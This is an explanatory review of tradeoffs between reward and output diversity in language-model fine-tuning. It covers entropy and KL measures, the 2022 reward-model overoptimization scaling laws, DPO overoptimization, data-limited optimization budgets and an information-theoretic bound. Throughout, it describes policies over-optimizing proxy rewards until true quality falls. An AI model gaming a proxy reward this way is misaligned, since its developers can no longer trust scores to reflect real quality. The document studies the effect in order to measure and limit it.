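# Tradeoff laws between reward gained and diversity lost in fine-tuning

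## What is gained, what is lost, and what would count as a law

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a generative model, which can already produce text, code or images, to a narrower purpose. A language model generates one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a probability distribution over all the responses it could give to a prompt. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this distribution a policy.

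Fine-tuning on a reward changes the policy so that its responses receive higher scores. Often the scores are based indirectly on human judgments, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2023) describes the usual recipe. Developers first train the model on demonstrations of good answers. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Finally, they have the first model generate answers and adjust it to favour those that the reward model scores highly.

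When a program can check an answer, as in mathematics or coding, the check can supply the reward, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A widely used algorithm for RLVR is GRPO, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *SCOPE-RL*. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, compares each response's reward with the group average, and makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely.

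Fine-tuning for reward usually also makes a model's outputs less varied. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* reports that users notice prose that all sounds alike, poems that drift into rhyme when nobody asked for it, and "random" numbers that aren't random. It also notes that drawing many attempts and keeping the best one helps little when a model gives nearly the same answer every time.

If diversity fell along a fixed curve as reward rose, a developer could predict one from the other and stop training before diversity collapsed. Here, a tradeoff law means a formula with a few fitted constants that predicts either quantity from the other on data not used in the fitting. Whether such a law exists depends a good deal on which measures of reward and diversity are used.

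### Which reward

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the standard setup, in which human preferences amount to a gold reward that nobody observes directly. Developers estimate a proxy reward from a limited set of comparisons between pairs of responses, and training then raises that proxy.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured both the proxy reward and the "gold" reward it was meant to approximate. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. As they optimized against a proxy, the gold reward rose and then fell. A curve of diversity against proxy reward could therefore show reward rising steadily as diversity fell, long after the gold reward had begun to drop.

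RLVR narrows this gap because a checker tests correctness more or less directly, but some gap remains. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that reusing each batch of responses for more updates raised the reward on training problems, while average accuracy on test problems of the same kind rose by less than 1%.

### Which diversity

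The measure that turns up most often is token entropy. At one position in a response it is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

summed over every token v in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A certain next token has entropy 0, and an even choice between two tokens has entropy log 2, about 0.69. "Policy entropy" in a training log is normally the average of this over all the tokens of the sampled responses. It costs almost nothing to record, which probably explains much of its popularity.

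Entropy of whole responses uses the same formula, with complete responses in place of tokens. Wang and colleagues prove that it equals the sum of token entropies along each response, averaged over sampled responses. Their proof pads every response to a common length. They point out that the per-token average in training logs is a different statistic, because response length can change. If a model goes from 500 tokens at 0.3 nats each to 1,000 tokens at 0.2, the average falls by a third while the total rises from 150 nats to 200. *PrAg-PO* (2026) calls whole-response entropy the more faithful measure of diversity but intractable to compute. The exact sum over all possible responses is intractable, but one can estimate the entropy by sampling responses and averaging their negative log-probabilities.

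Neither entropy registers meaning. Two proofs that differ only in phrasing count as two different responses, and a model can be unsure about wording while always choosing the same method. How much this matters in practice is a point on which the evidence divides:

- Jin and colleagues, training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with several variants of GRPO, found that entropy and the diversity of responses moved closely together.
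- Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, compared GRPO with a method in which a copy of the model, shown a correct answer, teaches the model itself. On science questions the self-taught models had higher token entropy and yet gained less from extra attempts.
- *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports that fine-tuning nearly triples the amount by which diversity of meaning rises with each unit of token entropy.
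- In a family of image generators, *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) reports that policy entropy cannot move at all, since the noise schedule fixes it, while the images still converge on one look.

These results are compatible if entropy is a fair measure within one model and one training recipe but a poor one for comparing models or recipes.

Pairwise distance gets closer to what a reader or viewer would notice. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts, turned each summary into a vector with Sentence-BERT, and took 1 minus the average cosine similarity between vectors. Compared with training on demonstrations alone, RLHF substantially lowered this score and also lowered a count of distinct word sequences. A third measure, based on whether sentences from different summaries contradict each other, showed no meaningful difference. Results for instruction-following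 models were unclear, and the team suspected that the measures suit short outputs and that differences in length distort them. For images, *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Zhai, Kasa and colleagues, 2026) averages a perceptual distance called DreamSim over all pairs in a batch of four.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Nicolicioiu and colleagues treat its rise with k as a measure of "functional diversity". The 7-billion-parameter model Olmo-3, trained with GRPO, averaged 62.0% on one attempt and 84.0% on sixteen. When trained with self-distillation, it did better on one attempt, at 69.1%, but worse on sixteen, at 75.5%.

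The slope reflects how success is spread across problems, not how varied the correct answers are. On a single problem with success rate p, pass@k for independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which depends only on p and k. A model that solves each problem half the time and a model that solves half the problems every time both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at sixteen attempts the first scores almost 100% and the second still scores 50%.

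### KL divergence is a distance, not a diversity

Many published curves have KL divergence on one axis. It measures how far the tuned policy π has moved from the starting policy π₀:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)].

Splitting the logarithm gives

KL(π‖π₀) = −Σ π(y) log π₀(y) − H(π).

The first term on the right is the cross-entropy to the starting model, which is large when the tuned policy favours responses the starting model rarely gives. The second term is the tuned policy's entropy. KL can therefore grow because the policy has narrowed, or because it has moved to unusual responses while staying just as broad. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this identity and describes it as an equivalence between a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. The equivalence is exact only if the starting model gives every response the same probability, which is not true of any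 useful model.

Developers often subtract β times the KL from the reward, to hold the policy near its start. The best policy for this combined objective has a simple form:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β).

Each response's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that such a policy cannot collapse, because every response keeps a probability above zero. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same formula and conclude nearly the opposite. With β at 0.001, if two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.01, the one with the higher reward becomes e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. The other response still has a probability above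 zero but will almost never be sampled, so GX-Chen and colleagues' conclusion is the better one for anyone who cares about outputs.

When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty, performance dropped, as expected, but so did diversity. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) found that the penalty's effect depends on the starting model. On a task called PantryPlan, where the untrained policy scored 0.91 on the paper's diversity measure, a strong penalty kept diversity at 0.93 and pass@8 at 0.83. On another task, MathIR, the same penalty left diversity at 0.10 and cut pass@8 to 0.21, while a rival method that rehearses known solutions reached a pass@8 of 0.82.

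KL is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning increases KL far more than best-of-n sampling does, and they warn against using it to compare how much two methods have optimized. A policy can change in ways that are unrelated to the reward but still increase KL.

### Four answers

In a toy example, four possible answers have starting probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. One earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing. Training multiplies the rewarded answer's probability by 4, then rescales all four to sum to 1. The result is the KL-penalized optimum above with β at about 0.72.

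| | Start | Commonest answer rewarded | Rarest answer rewarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilities | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.73, 0.14, 0.09, 0.05 | 0.31, 0.23, 0.15, 0.31 |
| Average reward | 0.40 or 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.280 | 0.862 | 1.352 |
| Cross-entropy to start | 1.280 | 1.082 | 1.516 |
| KL from start | 0 | 0.220 | 0.164 |

Reward has gone up in both the middle and right-hand columns, but entropy has gone down in the middle column and up in the right-hand one. Reward can therefore increase without a loss of entropy. KL has grown in both columns, so its growth can't be used to tell whether entropy rose or fell.

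If only one answer earns reward, entropy eventually falls. When that answer is initially the rarest, raising its multiplier first increases entropy, which peaks at a multiplier of about 3 and returns to its starting value at about 7. At a multiplier of 100, entropy is 0.37 nats and reward is 0.92. How much entropy changes for a given gain in reward depends on where the policy starts and how far it has moved, which makes the tradeoff hard to describe with a single curve.

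The end point changes when several answers are correct. Suppose the most common and the rarest answers both earn 1. Their odds stay at 4 to 1 under the optimal policy, because the same factor multiplies both. GX-Chen and colleagues and Nicolicioiu and colleagues both stress this property. As reward approaches 1, entropy levels off at 0.50 nats. Real training often loses more diversity than the reward requires. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies that end up on a narrow subset of solutions even though others earn as much or nearly as much.

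Some of the lost diversity is no loss at all, because it comes from giving fewer wrong answers. If ρ is the share of correct answers, total entropy equals the entropy of the right-or-wrong split, plus ρ times the entropy among correct answers, plus (1 − ρ) times the entropy among wrong ones. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) reports that entropy is usually several times higher among wrong answers than among correct ones, so rising accuracy lowers the total by itself. In the table's middle column, the three wrong answers keep their proportions of 3 to 2 to 1 throughout, and the entire fall in entropy from 1.28 to 0.86 comes from probability moving off them. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by counting diversity only among outputs that pass a quality threshold.

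### The path and the frontier

On a plot of entropy against reward, the policy in the toy case traces a path as the multiplier grows. For any given reward, the most varied policy would spread the remaining probability evenly over the three wrong answers. At a reward of 0.73, its entropy would be 0.89 nats, against 0.86 on the path. At 0.40, it would be 1.33, against 1.28 for the starting policy. From a reward of 0.25 upwards, these maxima form the frontier (often "Pareto frontier"), the points at which neither reward nor diversity can rise without the other falling. When the rarest answer earned the reward, both could rise because the policy started well inside the frontier.

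Nobody can compute the maximum over all possible policies for a real model, and the resulting curve would have an odd shape anyway, because the easiest way to raise entropy is to give as many different wrong answers as possible. Papers mostly plot the paths that particular methods follow. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) draws "Pareto frontiers" for its own method and for a reward-only baseline by varying the number of training steps or the sampling temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before each draw. Its own curve stays above the baseline's throughout training, so the baseline's curve was not a frontier, and the higher one may not be either. Kirk and colleagues, who are more careful here, expect that a frontier exists but think current methods have not reached it yet.

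Zhai and colleagues do derive one, for images, but they measure reward by its guaranteed minimum instead of its average. Their frontier policy removes every image below the minimum from the starting model's distribution and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. Raising the minimum moves the policy along the frontier. Reweighting the starting distribution by an exponential of the reward, as in the toy case, gives a different curve because it always leaves a little probability on images below the minimum.

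The theorem assumes that deleting outputs never increases diversity. This holds for a count of possible outputs, but it can fail for entropy. If one answer has probability 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, deleting the first raises entropy from 0.17 to 1.10 nats. Average pairwise distance, which Zhai and colleagues use in their experiments, can rise in the same way. They do say that the theorem covers only measures that satisfy the assumption.

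A developer can use a curve fitted to one recipe's path to predict what that recipe will do, but only a frontier could show that no better recipe exists.

### Four tests

The first test is fit, which requires a formula to describe the checkpoints of the run that supplied its constants. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), for instance, gives accuracy as −a·e^H + b, where H is the policy entropy and a and b are fitted constants. Fit is the easiest test to pass, because entropy and accuracy each tend to move in one direction during training, and a flexible curve can join almost any two such quantities. Even so, Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for their proxy scores, and they concede that their formula for gold reward under reinforcement learning probably breaks down near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

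A harder test is to fit the constants on the early part of a run, or on mild optimization, and predict what comes later. Gao and colleagues set the standard for this when they settled on their best-of-n formula after seeing data up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats of KL) and only then extended the experiment to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). Choosing a formula after seeing all the data and then holding out half of it gives weaker evidence, because the held-out half has already influenced the choice.

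Another test is whether the formula transfers to other models, training methods and data. The constants might carry over unchanged, or they might shift in a way that someone can predict from, say, model size. If only the shape carries over and every new case needs a fresh fit, the formula describes each case well but predicts little. Transfer can also fail outright. Jin and colleagues trained only on mathematics and correlated entropy with average accuracy on several benchmarks. The rank correlation was −0.89 on a coding benchmark and +0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark, so no single curve in which accuracy falls as entropy rises could fit both.

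The last test is to change diversity deliberately, by some means other than longer training, and check whether reward moves as the formula predicts. Jin and colleagues did this by adding an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its level before the training run. Entropy dipped, recovered and then hovered around that level, while accuracy on a set of competition problems kept rising and surpassed that of the run without the bonus. Wang and colleagues steered entropy to four different targets and got the best average accuracy at one of the middle ones. A formula that forecasts well but fails this test is still useful for forecasting if the training recipe stays the same, but it can't be used to estimate how much reward would be lost by protecting diversity.

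## Reward against distance from the starting model: the 2022 curves and their 2026 extension

The best-known tradeoff curves plot reward against KL divergence from the starting model, not against diversity. Gao and colleagues studied how far a policy can be optimized for a proxy reward before the gold reward starts to fall. They found a formula with two fitted constants for best-of-n sampling and a slightly different one for reinforcement learning. Other researchers have since applied the reinforcement learning formula to a different kind of training. In 2026, a group at MIT worked out how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of preference data.

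### Two formulas in the square root of KL

Both formulas use the square root of KL, written d. The idea comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which reports that reward model scores rose roughly linearly with √KL during RLHF. The paper's explanation is that nobody has yet optimized the starting policy for reward, so a small change to the policy should change the reward in proportion, while KL grows with the square of the change. Doubling a small change therefore doubles the reward gain and quadruples the KL, which makes the gain proportional to √KL. The relationship can stop being linear once the changes are no longer small.

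Gao and colleagues used GPT-3-family policies, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, that had already been trained on human demonstrations. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the one their gold reward model scored higher as preferred, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They optimized against each proxy with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and separately with reinforcement learning, using the PPO algorithm mostly without a KL penalty. They set the starting policy's average gold reward to 0 and measured gains in standard deviations of the gold score.

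The gold reward R followed

- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
- R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. This β is unrelated to the weight on a KL penalty, which is often written with the same letter. Best-of-n requires no measurement of d, because the KL depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n.

The α term describes the initial rise in gold reward, and the β term describes the loss that builds up with distance. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data, where a high proxy score is weak evidence of a high gold reward. They also considered random noise in the proxy. If the gold reward and the noise are independent and normally distributed, gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Gold reward did fall, so this kind of noise cannot be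 the only cause.

### Where the peaks lie

For best-of-n, the slope of the formula is α − 2βd, so R peaks at d = α/2β, where R = α²/4β. (A caption in the paper's appendix gives the maximum score as α/2β, but that is the distance at the maximum.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so R peaks at log d = α/β − 1, where R = βd.

The formulas are simpler when distance and gold reward are measured as fractions of their values at the peak. If x is the fraction of the peak distance, the fraction of the maximum gold reward is x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning. The two constants affect only the position and height of the peak, so the shape is always the same. At half the peak distance, best-of-n has 75% of its maximum gain and reinforcement learning has 85%. The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7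 times for reinforcement learning.

To see how this could work as a stopping rule, suppose a developer pays people to judge best-of-n outputs at several values of n, and the fit gives α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Samples per prompt (n) | KL (nats) | d | Predicted gold gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 (the peak) | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

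The gain predicted by the formula peaks at 1,400 samples. A sensible developer would stop much earlier, since 100 samples give 94% of the maximum gain and 12 give three-quarters of it.

The location of the peak is also hard to estimate. If the true β were 0.16, the peak would be at about 47,000 samples, and if it were 0.24, at about 210. The curve is so flat near the top that this hardly matters, and 1,400 samples would give 96% of the best possible gain in both cases. Errors in β matter more for reinforcement learning because the peak's location depends exponentially on α/β. If a fit gives α = 3β, the predicted peak is at a KL of 55 nats. If β is wrong by 20% in either direction, the true peak is at about 20 or 245 nats, and stopping at 55 gives only about 82% of the possible gain.

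### How well the formulas forecast

The best-of-n formula has produced one real forecast that held up, the extension from 1,000 samples to 60,000. Although the number of samples grew 60-fold, d, the distance used in the formula, grew only about 30%, from about 2.4 to 3.2.

The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. Gao and colleagues chose it after experimenting with all their curves, then checked that constants fitted at low KL predicted the gold reward at higher KL. They would have preferred a formula with a finite slope at d = 0. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) gives a finite slope, but the resulting formula extrapolated substantially worse. Replacing the logarithm with a power of d required a third constant, and the best-fitting powers were so small that the result was nearly a logarithm.

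The constants also changed smoothly with proxy size, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fit every size, so only β had to change. A developer could therefore fit the curves for several small proxies and predict the peak for a larger one. Gao and colleagues left out two proxies smaller than 3 million parameters, which were barely better than chance and did not follow the trend.

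Proxies of every size stayed close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. More data helped after that, but α and β did not follow a clean curve. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, which had started from a lower gold score, but both peaked at almost the same KL. This is useful for anyone who wants to tune on a small model, although the comparison covers only two sizes.

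Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict what happens when developers periodically collect fresh comparisons and retrain the proxy. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, with the same constants every time. Adding up the rounds gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k),

so retraining adds βd log k. The trouble is that this relies on the part of the curve near the start, where the formula is least trustworthy. With enough rounds the predicted reward grows without limit, and Gao and colleagues accept that the result can only hold up to some number of rounds.

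In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round, gains flattened after about three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. The log k term also flattens, with the second, third and fourth rounds adding 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29 in units of βd. But almost any process with diminishing returns would flatten in a similar way, so the experiment supports the direction of the prediction more than the formula.

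### Does the gold reward always turn down?

With a positive β, both formulas guarantee a peak. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show that for best-of-n a peak depends on the proxy's largest errors. They take a proxy score equal to a bounded gold reward plus an independent error:

- If the errors follow a normal distribution, drawing more samples never hurts.
- If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, whose extremes are more common, the gold reward levels off.
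- If extreme errors are more common still, as in a Student-t distribution, a very high score eventually reflects a large error and carries no information about quality. The gold reward then falls back towards that of a random response.

Even when scoring errors are normally distributed, best-of-n can do worse than picking a response at random if bad responses have the most variable scores.

Gui and colleagues then looked for downturns in public data with 32 responses per prompt, covering five tasks with checkable answers and several learned reward models. They found few downturns, all in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers per mathematics problem, they found one clear downturn, with a reward model that scored answers without seeing the questions. Accuracy peaked at 4 samples and was 6 percentage points lower at 256.

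These results don't contradict the 2022 curves. In the formula's units, 32 samples correspond to a d of about 1.6 and 256 samples to about 2.1, and the peak in the invented example above was at 2.5. But the results do undermine confidence in extrapolation. Best-of-n with N samples depends mostly on the top 1/N of the proxy's scores, so a curve that is still rising at N provides almost no information about the responses that determine the outcome at 100N. Gui and colleagues advise developers never to extrapolate a rising curve beyond the number of samples they have. By their argument, the successful forecast to 60,000 samples depended on those particular reward models, and another proxy with the same curve up to 1,000 samples could have behaved differently.

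### KL penalties and comparisons between methods

In Gao and colleagues' runs, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping earlier. Runs with different penalties fell on the same curve of gold reward against KL, and a stronger penalty only made a run settle closer to the starting model. In an online discussion of the paper, Gao and colleagues said they were less sure of this than of their other results. They had seen the pattern fail with other hyperparameters (training algorithm settings), but had also seen it hold in other environments.

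At the same KL, the penalized runs had higher proxy scores than the unpenalized ones but no more gold reward. The policies must therefore have differed, even though they matched in KL and gold reward. These measurements don't show that the policies were equally diverse, so the claim that "the penalty acts like early stopping" applies only to gold reward, not diversity.

They warn against comparing methods by KL because each method moves the policy differently. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the previous one, and without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods' gold reward curves looked much more alike when plotted against proxy score instead of KL, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A developer therefore can't use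 the KL at which gold reward peaks for one method as a limit for the other.

### From distance to entropy

None of these curves plots diversity. In the same online discussion, a reader asked how the plots would look with output entropy instead of KL. A member of Gao's team had no data to hand, but recalled that entropy typically falls roughly linearly over training, sometimes a little faster at the start, and is noisier than KL. He expected a similar graph with a worse fit.

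That recollection is enough to work out what the curve would be. Let t be the number of training steps. If KL grows in proportion to t², then d grows in proportion to t. If entropy falls linearly, the entropy lost, L = H₀ − H, also grows in proportion to t. So d is proportional to L, and substituting one for the other in the reinforcement learning formula gives

R = L(A − B log L),

where A and B are new constants. The shape around the peak is the same as before. If gold reward peaks when the policy has lost 0.6 nats, say, the first 0.3 nats bring 85% of the gain and the next 0.3 bring the remaining 15%. Past the peak, the policy loses entropy and gold reward together.

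This is an inference from an informal remark, and nobody fitted it to data. It can't hold throughout a long enough run, because entropy can't fall below zero while KL can keep growing. It would also fail under a KL penalty, since KL then levels off. The ratio between d and L probably differs between recipes, so A and B would need to be refitted for each one.

If entropy is measured over whole responses, the sum of entropy and KL is the cross-entropy to the starting model. Early in training, entropy falls faster than KL rises, so the cross-entropy falls, which means the policy is concentrating on responses that the starting model already favoured. Later the squared term dominates and most of the KL comes from responses that the starting model would rarely give, so a large KL late in a run mostly reflects drift rather than lost variety.

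Entropy can rise during overoptimization. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, replacing the KL penalty with a reward for high entropy. The entropy term grew over training in overoptimized runs and shrank in stable ones. At 2.8 billion parameters, every version with the entropy reward overoptimized and failed to beat the model trained only on demonstrations, while training with a KL penalty stayed stable at a learning rate at least ten times higher.

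These experiments used a single run per setting. They also rewarded the policy for entropy, which Gao and colleagues did not do. Still, they are a reason not to rely on an entropy curve alone, since a developer watching for entropy to fall too low would have missed these failures.

### Preference training without a reward model

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward. The result is the penalty weight times log(π/π₀), plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. DPO trains the policy so that this implied reward is higher for the preferred response in each pair. Since there is no separate reward model to exploit, one might hope that overoptimization would disappear.

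Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, with seven penalty weights each. In place of a gold reward, they used the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's reference summaries. This win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. Runs with a weak penalty often peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. DPO and SLiC followed a similar pattern with another model, Gemma2-2b, on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue.

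The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d) with d = √KL, fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n formula apart from a possible constant term, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore support √KL as the right axis but don't show which of the two formulas is correct. The comparison also covers only fit, which is the easiest of the tests.

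Gao and colleagues found that policy size barely affected overoptimization, while Rafailov and colleagues found that it mattered a great deal. Their smallest model reached much higher KL and began to overoptimize almost immediately, while their largest, trained with IPO, showed little or no decline. The likely reason for the difference is that in DPO the policy is also the reward model, so enlarging the policy improves the reward model too. In the 2022 experiments, larger reward models were harder to exploit.

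Rafailov and colleagues give a small example with three possible responses, A, B and C, and two contradictory comparisons, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. If A and B start out equally likely, any policy that keeps them equally likely minimizes the DPO loss. One such policy splits its answers evenly between A and B and has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Another gives C almost every time, although C appears in neither comparison, and has an entropy near zero. How much diversity survives therefore depends on the optimizer and the starting point, and can't be predicted from the loss alone.

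### How much optimization the data can support

The 2022 experiments left open how the curve depends on the number of comparisons behind the proxy. Three MIT researchers propose an answer in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Either the budget K or the logarithm of the amount of data, whichever is smaller, limits the gain. For a simplified model, they prove that no policy can gain more than σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where σ is the standard deviation of gold reward among responses. The limit from K applies however good the data are.

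The limit from M comes from a counting argument. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and only some of those suit a given prompt. In the model, each response in a fixed universe suits a given prompt with probability p, independently of the others. If p is high, a comparison collected for one prompt is informative about many other prompts, so p represents how well preference data generalizes. On average, the data cover at most 2pM suitable answers, and the best of m draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is only about σ√(2 log m) above the mean.

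The suggested budget is a K close to log(pM), where the two limits meet. A smaller K leaves part of the possible gain unused, while a larger K risks overoptimizing the policy when the data can't support any further gain. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by only 2.3 nats. For best-of-n, where K is close to log n − 1, the rule makes the number of samples grow in proportion to pM.

This rule is not much help yet in choosing an actual budget, because nobody knows p. With 300,000 comparisons, p = 1 gives a budget of 12.6 nats and p = 0.01 gives 8.0, which for best-of-n is a hundredfold difference in n. The theory also leaves a gap, because the policies that the researchers construct to show that the bound is nearly attainable have log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM), which is only about half as many nats when M is large and p is near 1. A developer could use the rule to adjust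 a working budget when more data arrives, but not to choose the initial budget.

A 70-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers raised M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses apiece and recorded the highest gold reward it reached at any amount of optimization. They fitted a + b·f(M) to these peaks for four choices of the function f. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each fit explains, for some of the settings. "Reweighting" means giving each of the 8,192 responses a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy score, to imitate training with a KL penalty.

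| Proxy size | Preference labels | Optimization | √log M | log M | √M | M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | exact | reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Peak reward clearly grows very slowly with the amount of data, M, and the fits rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish much less clearly between √log M and log M. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, log M fits about as well as √log M, and slightly better when the labels are noisy. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, statistical tests favour √log M.

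The near-tie isn't surprising, because log M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and √log M is almost linear in log M over that range. The two curves never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise, so telling them apart would take a far wider range of M or much less noise. The fitted formula also differs slightly from the theory, which has p inside the square root, as in √log(pM). The fits therefore provide no estimate of p, which the budget rule needs. They also test the rule only indirectly, because they are fits to the height of the peak, not to the KL at which it occurs.

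The curves held despite some departures from the theory. Gold scores for individual prompts were visibly skewed rather than normally distributed, and the noisy labels disagreed with the exact ones in about a third of cases. But the researchers did not train a policy. Best-of-n and reweighting both choose among responses the starting model has already written, whereas reinforcement learning can move a policy toward responses the starting model would almost never write. The researchers name policy training and human preferences as the next things to test.

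The reweighting experiments start with uniform weights over the 8,192 sampled responses, so the KL divergence K exactly equals the entropy lost. The initial entropy is log 8,192, or 9.0 nats. When K reaches 8 nats, 1.0 nat remains, about the entropy of an even choice among three responses. In this setting, K therefore measures lost diversity as well as distance, and the √K limit applies to the reward that can be gained for a given loss of entropy. However, this entropy measures variety only among those particular samples.

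## The largest reward gain possible at a given distance

Gao and colleagues found their curves by fitting formulas to experiments, so a different reward model or training method might have produced different curves. If we know how reward varies among the starting model's responses, we can calculate the highest average reward that any policy can reach at a given KL divergence without fitting a formula to experiments. A developer can then tell how much more reward a better training method could gain at that divergence.

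### The square-root bound

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, considers rewards whose tails under the starting model are no heavier than those of a normal (Gaussian) distribution. In other words, extreme scores are at least as rare as they would be on a bell curve. He proves that every policy then satisfies

gain ≤ σ√(2·KL).

The gain is the tuned policy's average reward minus the starting model's. For normally distributed rewards, σ is their standard deviation. For other rewards, σ is a constant for which the tail condition below holds, and can be larger than the standard deviation.

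The proof is short. Take any function h that gives each response a number, multiply each starting probability by e^h, and rescale the results to add up to 1. KL divergence is never negative, so the KL of the tuned policy π from this new policy is at least zero. Writing that out gives

E[h] ≤ KL + log E₀[e^h],

where E averages over the tuned policy's responses, E₀ averages over the starting model's, and KL is the divergence of π from the starting model.

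Now let h = t(r − μ), where r is the reward, μ is its average under the starting model and t is any positive number. The left side becomes t times the gain. The tail condition is that the last term is at most t²σ²/2, which is its exact value for a normal distribution. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every positive t, so we can pick the t that makes the right side smallest. The minimum is σ√(2·KL), at t = √(2·KL)/σ.

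A KL of half a nat therefore allows a gain of at most σ, 2 nats at most 2σ, and 8 nats at most 4σ. The proof does not depend on the training method. As Mroueh points out, no algorithm can exceed the bound, and only a starting model with heavier reward tails can raise it.

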